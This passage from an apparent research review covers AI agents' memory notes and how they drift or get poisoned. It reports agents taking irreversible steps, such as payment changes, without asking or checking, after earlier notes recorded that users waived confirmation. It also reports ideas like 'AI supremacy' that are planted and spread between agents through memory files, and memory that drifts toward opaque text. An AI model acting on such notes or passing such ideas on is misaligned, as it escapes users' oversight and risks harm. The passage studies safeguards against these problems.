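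A single harmless conversation can also produce a note with dangerous effects. In another experiment, users told agents doing minor cleanup jobs that the agents didn't need to keep asking for confirmation. The agents wrote this down, and Liang and colleagues gave the notes to fresh copies of the same model facing high-stakes tasks, such as changes to payments. The researchers measured how often an agent took an irreversible step without asking the user or running a check that would have revealed a problem. With notes, the rate was 66% to 81% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 35% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.7, depending on the type of task. Without notes, it was below 1%.

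A careful reader could predict part of this. One note records that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". That such notes would also make agents skip checks they could run without disturbing anyone is less obvious. The size of the effect was also hard to predict. A model rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said, but these ratings didn't consistently predict how often the notes led to unsafe actions.

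The agents wrote these notes without any selection between versions, so the notes are not an example of drift. But they provide some of the few measurements of goals rather than scores. When users said "you should prioritize speed here", a model classified 77% to 99% of the resulting notes as turning the remark into a lasting goal, depending on which model wrote the notes. Only 32 of 575 notes limited the remark to the task at hand. No one seems to have tracked how an agent's goals change as its memory goes through many rounds of selection.

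### Ideas that someone plants

Someone can also plant harmful notes. In *Thought Virus*, the planted bias was hidden behind a number. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) studied ideas that agents pass on openly, by persuading one another.

In Papadopoulos and colleagues' first experiment, six agents shared a coding project. One could only send messages, and its system prompt promoted an idea, such as a love of whales or the supremacy of AI over humans. To find effective prompts, the researchers had the language model Kimi K2.5 write variations over several generations and kept those that spread best. They counted an agent as infected if, at the end of the experiment, its memory file clearly promoted the idea. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents based on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku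 4.5 or GPT-5.4.

In the second experiment, agents met in pairs and lost their context after each meeting, so an idea could last only in their files. Some ideas survived ten such steps. Others kept spreading but changed, because each agent reworded the message. A message about American dominance turned into a remark about the computer systems the agents ran on. The prompts that best preserved their message included an instruction to copy the text word for word. Adding a short warning about such ideas to an agent's system prompt made the agent almost immune to them.

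Although someone planted the ideas, the experiments are informative about drift because they combine selection for results with a language model as editor. The selected prompts stayed in plain language with a visible purpose, but they developed an odd shared style, with words such as "resonance", "mirrors" and "echoes" whatever the topic. The second experiment also supports the idea that a message weakens when it is reworded but not when it is copied exactly, which matters for playbooks that keep every entry unchanged.

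### Safeguards

Rewriting the whole memory in different words should remove most effects that depend on exact wording, although no one seems to have tested this on an agent's notes. Rewriting won't remove a bad rule that the text states plainly. It can also help an agent remember. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), an agent with a size limit on its memory recalled 76% of the tested information with rewriting and 14% without.

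However, repeatedly rewriting one summary into the next loses information. The chain of eight agents that Liu studied ended with about as much knowledge as a single agent had after four rounds. Writing each new version from the original records is therefore safer. Tam and colleagues kept a short digest of every attempt and let the agent open the full record, which improved results by 8.6% on average, compared with 0.3% for a rolling summary.

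A length limit on agent memory leaves less room for weak cues to add up and gives a reviewer less to read. But a limit too tight for full sentences encourages shorthand that people can't read.

Randomized trials like the ones Pham and colleagues ran on playbooks can also find harmful notes. Cloos and colleagues did a simpler version of this on the island. Removing the entries that described a technique made the agents worse at the task that needed it, and removing a false belief made them do better. To catch drift, a trial should also record behavior that doesn't affect the score, such as whether the agent asks before deleting something.

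Developers can detect slow changes by comparing versions of the memory. If they save it every week, they can run the same questions with the latest version and the first one, and look for unintended changes. Storing a rule as a short program also helps, because the agent can run it against past events and see where it fails. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that does this. In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) propose checking every change against trusted records before it enters the memory, but they have not tested this design in experiments.

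### An experiment that could settle the question

A direct test would give many copies of one agent the same long series of tasks and let each build its own memory over several hundred rounds. In one group, a program would keep the best-scoring version of the memory each round. In a second, it would keep a random version, so comparing the two groups would isolate the effect of selecting by score. A third group would also select by score but would reword the whole memory after every round, to test whether rewording stops drift toward opaque text. A fourth group could use a model trained to write and use the notes.

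The researchers would choose which behaviors to measure before the experiment began, including some that don't affect the score, such as asking before an irreversible step or admitting a failed attempt. They would save the memory at regular intervals and give pairs of versions to careful readers, who would predict which version made each behavior more common. The researchers would then run the agent with both versions. To reliably detect an increase in a behavior's frequency from 5% to 10%, they would need about 430 trials per version.

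If selection causes drift toward opaque text, the readers' predictions should get worse over time in the first group but not in the second. Perplexity would show whether the text was also becoming unreadable. Each group would need many copies because playbooks from the same procedure vary widely.
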